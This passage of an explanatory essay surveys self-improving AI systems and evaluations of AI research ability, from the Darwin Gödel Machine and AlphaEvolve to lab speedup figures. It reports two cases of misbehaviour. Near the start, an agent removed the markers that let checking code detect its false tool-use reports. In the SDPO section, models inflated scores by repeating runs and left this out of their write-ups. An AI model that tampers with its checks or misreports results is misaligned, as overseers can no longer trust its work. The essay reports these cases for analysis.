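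The agents could not change the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, but they could sometimes interfere with the test. One agent, given the task of reducing its false reports about which tools it had used, removed the markers that the checking code needed to detect those reports. Lenat had the same problem with the rule that assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

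Later systems remove some of these limits. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which writes itself new tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants are likely to do instead of by its own score. This rating is close to the idea of a gain per round, because it measures what an improvement leads to. The best agent the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

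AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs for problems that its users set. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model modifies some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the results. The process resembles brute-force evolution, except that the changes are informed guesses instead of random. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

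*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's practical uses, which include scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. Much of the work of training an AI model is matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, made one such calculation 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This is a feedback loop, but Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round takes months. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% every three months, training time would fall by only about a third in ten years.

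People still do much of the work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a method of computing on encrypted data. In that work, a human programmer writes the instructions, the first version of the code and the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

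Another system, AIDE2, works on an automated loop for running experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among such projects.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | How it tests a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of its code | Nothing in principle | A proof that the change is useful |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that asks for improvements | Language model | How much the new version improves other programs |
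| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, archive, choice of parents | Scores on programming problems |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for modifying it | Language model | Scores on tasks in several fields |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a problem set by the user | Language model, evaluator | The user's evaluator |
| AIDE2 | Tools and instructions for automated experiments | Language model | Scores on separate benchmarks |

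Every practical system in the table leaves its language model unchanged. This is probably why the coding agents levelled off near the best human designs, since better tools help a model use the ability it has but give it little new ability.

### Trained weights and source code

A few hundred lines of source code can define and train a simple version of a model like GPT-3. GPT-3's ability is in its 175 billion weights, numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Nobody chose these numbers or can read them the way a programmer reads a sorting routine.

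In the 1998 account, an AI that was bad at analogies could find the code responsible and write a better version. A language model can read the code that trained it, but no line of that code is responsible for analogies. To get better at them, it would have to change the training data or method, train a new model, and test whether that model had improved. It would be experimenting on a successor, and might not understand why a change worked.

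OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes AI research as a long process of getting an improvement into a core training run. People have to design the improvement, build the means to test it at scale and catch bugs during training, and a failure at any point can hold up the whole process. The meaning of recursive self-improvement has shifted accordingly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* defines it as the automation of AI research using AI agents, and does not mention programs that rewrite their own source code.

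Yudkowsky's picture still fits the tools around a model and the code that trains it, because both are ordinary software. An AI can edit a tool and test it within minutes. Changes to the training method matter most, but they are the slowest because they take effect only after a new training run.

This leaves little support for the idea of a small seed. A few programmers could still write the code for a language model, but the model can't do anything useful until someone trains it on a large part of the internet, using a building full of chips. However, the makers of language models needed less insight than Yudkowsky expected. In 2002 he thought programmers would have to work out the design of a mind in detail before self-improvement could begin, but training did much of that work for them. As a result, nobody fully understands even the first version, whereas he expected people to understand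 the seed but not what it became.

### Choosing experiments

If improvement depends on research, an AI's ability to improve itself depends on how good a researcher it is. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research ability, choosing experiments and learning from the results. To separate this from coding ability, they split the work between two agents. The tested agent could only describe experiments and read reports about them. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code.

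The eight tasks included choosing training data and adapting an existing model to a new purpose. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the details secret so that no model could have seen them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The comparison group was 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same chip and the same coding agent, and the best of their attempts became the standard for that task.

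The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by this model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they took, has doubled only about every 15 months throughout. The models have therefore recently become much faster at reaching good results, without a similar jump in the quality of their best results. Speed alone would help an intelligence explosion only while there were still good results to reach.

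Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most were tuned versions of a known recipe or combinations of known parts. A few changed the structure of a known part, but none contained an invention, meaning a part new to the literature. They found no inventions in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts either. However, the human experts' submissions also contained none, and only 8% changed a known part. Combining known methods is probably the sensible strategy with 40 hours on one chip, so the lack of inventions is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears.

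The models had a more specific weakness in telling real improvements from chance. Training involves randomness, so the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. The humans who made the strongest attempts first measured this variation, then ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

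### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's test of invention had a single target, a recent method called SDPO in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers asked two models that had never seen SDPO, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to find something equally good. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

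Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the best earlier method, but its version made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and Sol seems to have made this gain by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

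Both models inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs so that one would do well by luck, and the record of their reasoning shows they knew it would have this effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's did not mention them at all. A self-improving system that did this would keep useless changes and report them as progress, so people would have to check everything it produced.

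Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, using part of SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the full text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work as well as coming up with it. However, the test covered only one method, and a method that earned a paper is hard to match.

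### Running a whole project

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They gave it the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who had written each paper to grade the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional credit for chips, and full access to the internet.

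The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored two out of six and one out of six, both clear rejections. Surprisingly, originality was not the worst problem, since one paper scored three out of four for it. The agent proposed research directions much like those the authors had taken. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, concluded that they did not work, and presented these weak negative results as findings.

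It also managed the project badly. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half its budget. AI reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times and never accepted one. They pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent usually responded by adding a caveat instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

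Reviewer bias would hardly explain scores this low. The reviewers did know that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the questions themselves.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the models tested. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, meaning it was slightly worse than the best experts at choosing experiments. Opus 5.5 might have done better. But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7 and still could not make SDPO work.

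The tasks explain more of the difference between the two studies. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their models a fixed problem and a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When they withheld the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks this could be chance, but an older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. Kirgis and colleagues' agent had no score and had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

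Other tests confirm that models are weaker at deciding what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% by chance. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose small experiments based on recent papers, then tried to run all 415 of them. Three AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, a good rate, but the models were less good at ranking the experiments. Their top choices were better than a random pick, but not clearly better than the experiments they had written down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that models matched the broad directions of a field but fell far behind on the concrete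 approaches.

AI is now very good at searching for improvements when someone else has defined what an improvement is, but much worse at finding a new approach or recognising a dead end. A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible shows why both abilities matter. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which agents beat the contest's human standard by searching through many training settings. But a single new training algorithm, Muon, which a person invented, had cut the training time by 21% in October 2024.

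### How much AI speeds up the laboratories

The laboratories have begun to publish figures on their use of AI in their own research. In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do clearly specified research jobs when a person directs it, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

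Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported this as agents doing three days' work for each day a researcher works. That description is too generous. The figure measures how long the agents run rather than how much they achieve, so eight hours spent on a mistake count as a full workday.

The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI says it also had far more computing power than the year before. OpenAI classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks and found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of that work. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

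OpenAI's figures from November are just as uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. Google DeepMind has set two warning levels for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind listed neither as reached for its model Gemini 4 Argon.

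These are mostly measures of activity. METR's estimate for Anthropic, that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, comes closest to measuring results, but its range is wide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

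### Present systems on the 2002 stages

On Yudkowsky's scale for understanding code, today's systems have passed every stage but the last. They can identify what code is for and relate a method to a measure of their own performance, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it rewrites its tools. At the last stage, an AI traces its intelligence to particular lines of code, which a language model can't do however capable it becomes, because its intelligence is not in its code.

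These systems are mostly at the third stage of the earlier table's four-stage scale for finding improvements. They find many small improvements, but usually find new kinds only after a company trains a better model. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, for example, submissions that changed the structure of a known method were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached the fourth stage in a limited way, because some of its changes made further ones possible.

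The leading laboratories are somewhere between the last two stages of Yudkowsky's scale for who does the work. AI writes most of their code, and people still supply most of the important ideas and decide which to pursue. But Opus 5.5 is already better than experts at choosing experiments for a fixed problem, while worse than they are at choosing the problem. This doesn't fit the assumption behind the scale, which is that an AI will approach its programmers' level in all kinds of work at about the same time.

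### What would show a gain per round of 1

None of these results measures the gain per round. A laboratory that makes progress 1.7 times as fast with AI still has its researchers and keeps buying chips, so its speed does not show what would happen if the AI had to continue alone.

A direct test would keep the chips fixed and leave people out. One model would get a set time to build a successor, and the successor would then get the same time and chips to build another. Suppose the first successor needs 20% less computing power than the original to do the same work, and in the second round it saves a further 25%. The laboratory would also have to let the original model attempt the second round, because it might have found more savings too. If the original saves 5%, the first improvement accounts for the other 20 percentage points, and the gain per round is about 1. If the original saves 15%,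 the gain is only about a half. The test would have to run for several rounds, because the gain could start high and then fall.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper used this design on a small scale, comparing the system with a version in which the original agent wrote every change. The comparison showed that the gain was above zero but not how large it was, and it covered only the tools around a fixed model.

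Jaffe and Sherburn's results provide one of the two figures needed for a less direct test. They compared the multipliers with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and found that the multiplier now doubles with every 4.6 points. The missing figure is the number of extra points the next model gains when experiments become twice as productive. If it is 4.6 or more, each improvement makes possible another at least as large. If it is 2.3, the gain per round is 0.5, and the improvements shrink toward zero unless people contribute to the research.

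This calculation assumes that results from a single chip apply to research on the largest models, which nobody has checked. OpenRSI, a project with university partners, plans tests in which an agent competes against the recipe that human researchers used. The agent will have up to 20,864 H100-hours per attempt, about 500 times as much as Jaffe and Sherburn allowed. These tests could show whether the multiplier still applies with that much compute, but they would still give the agent a fixed score to improve, the kind of research AI already does best.
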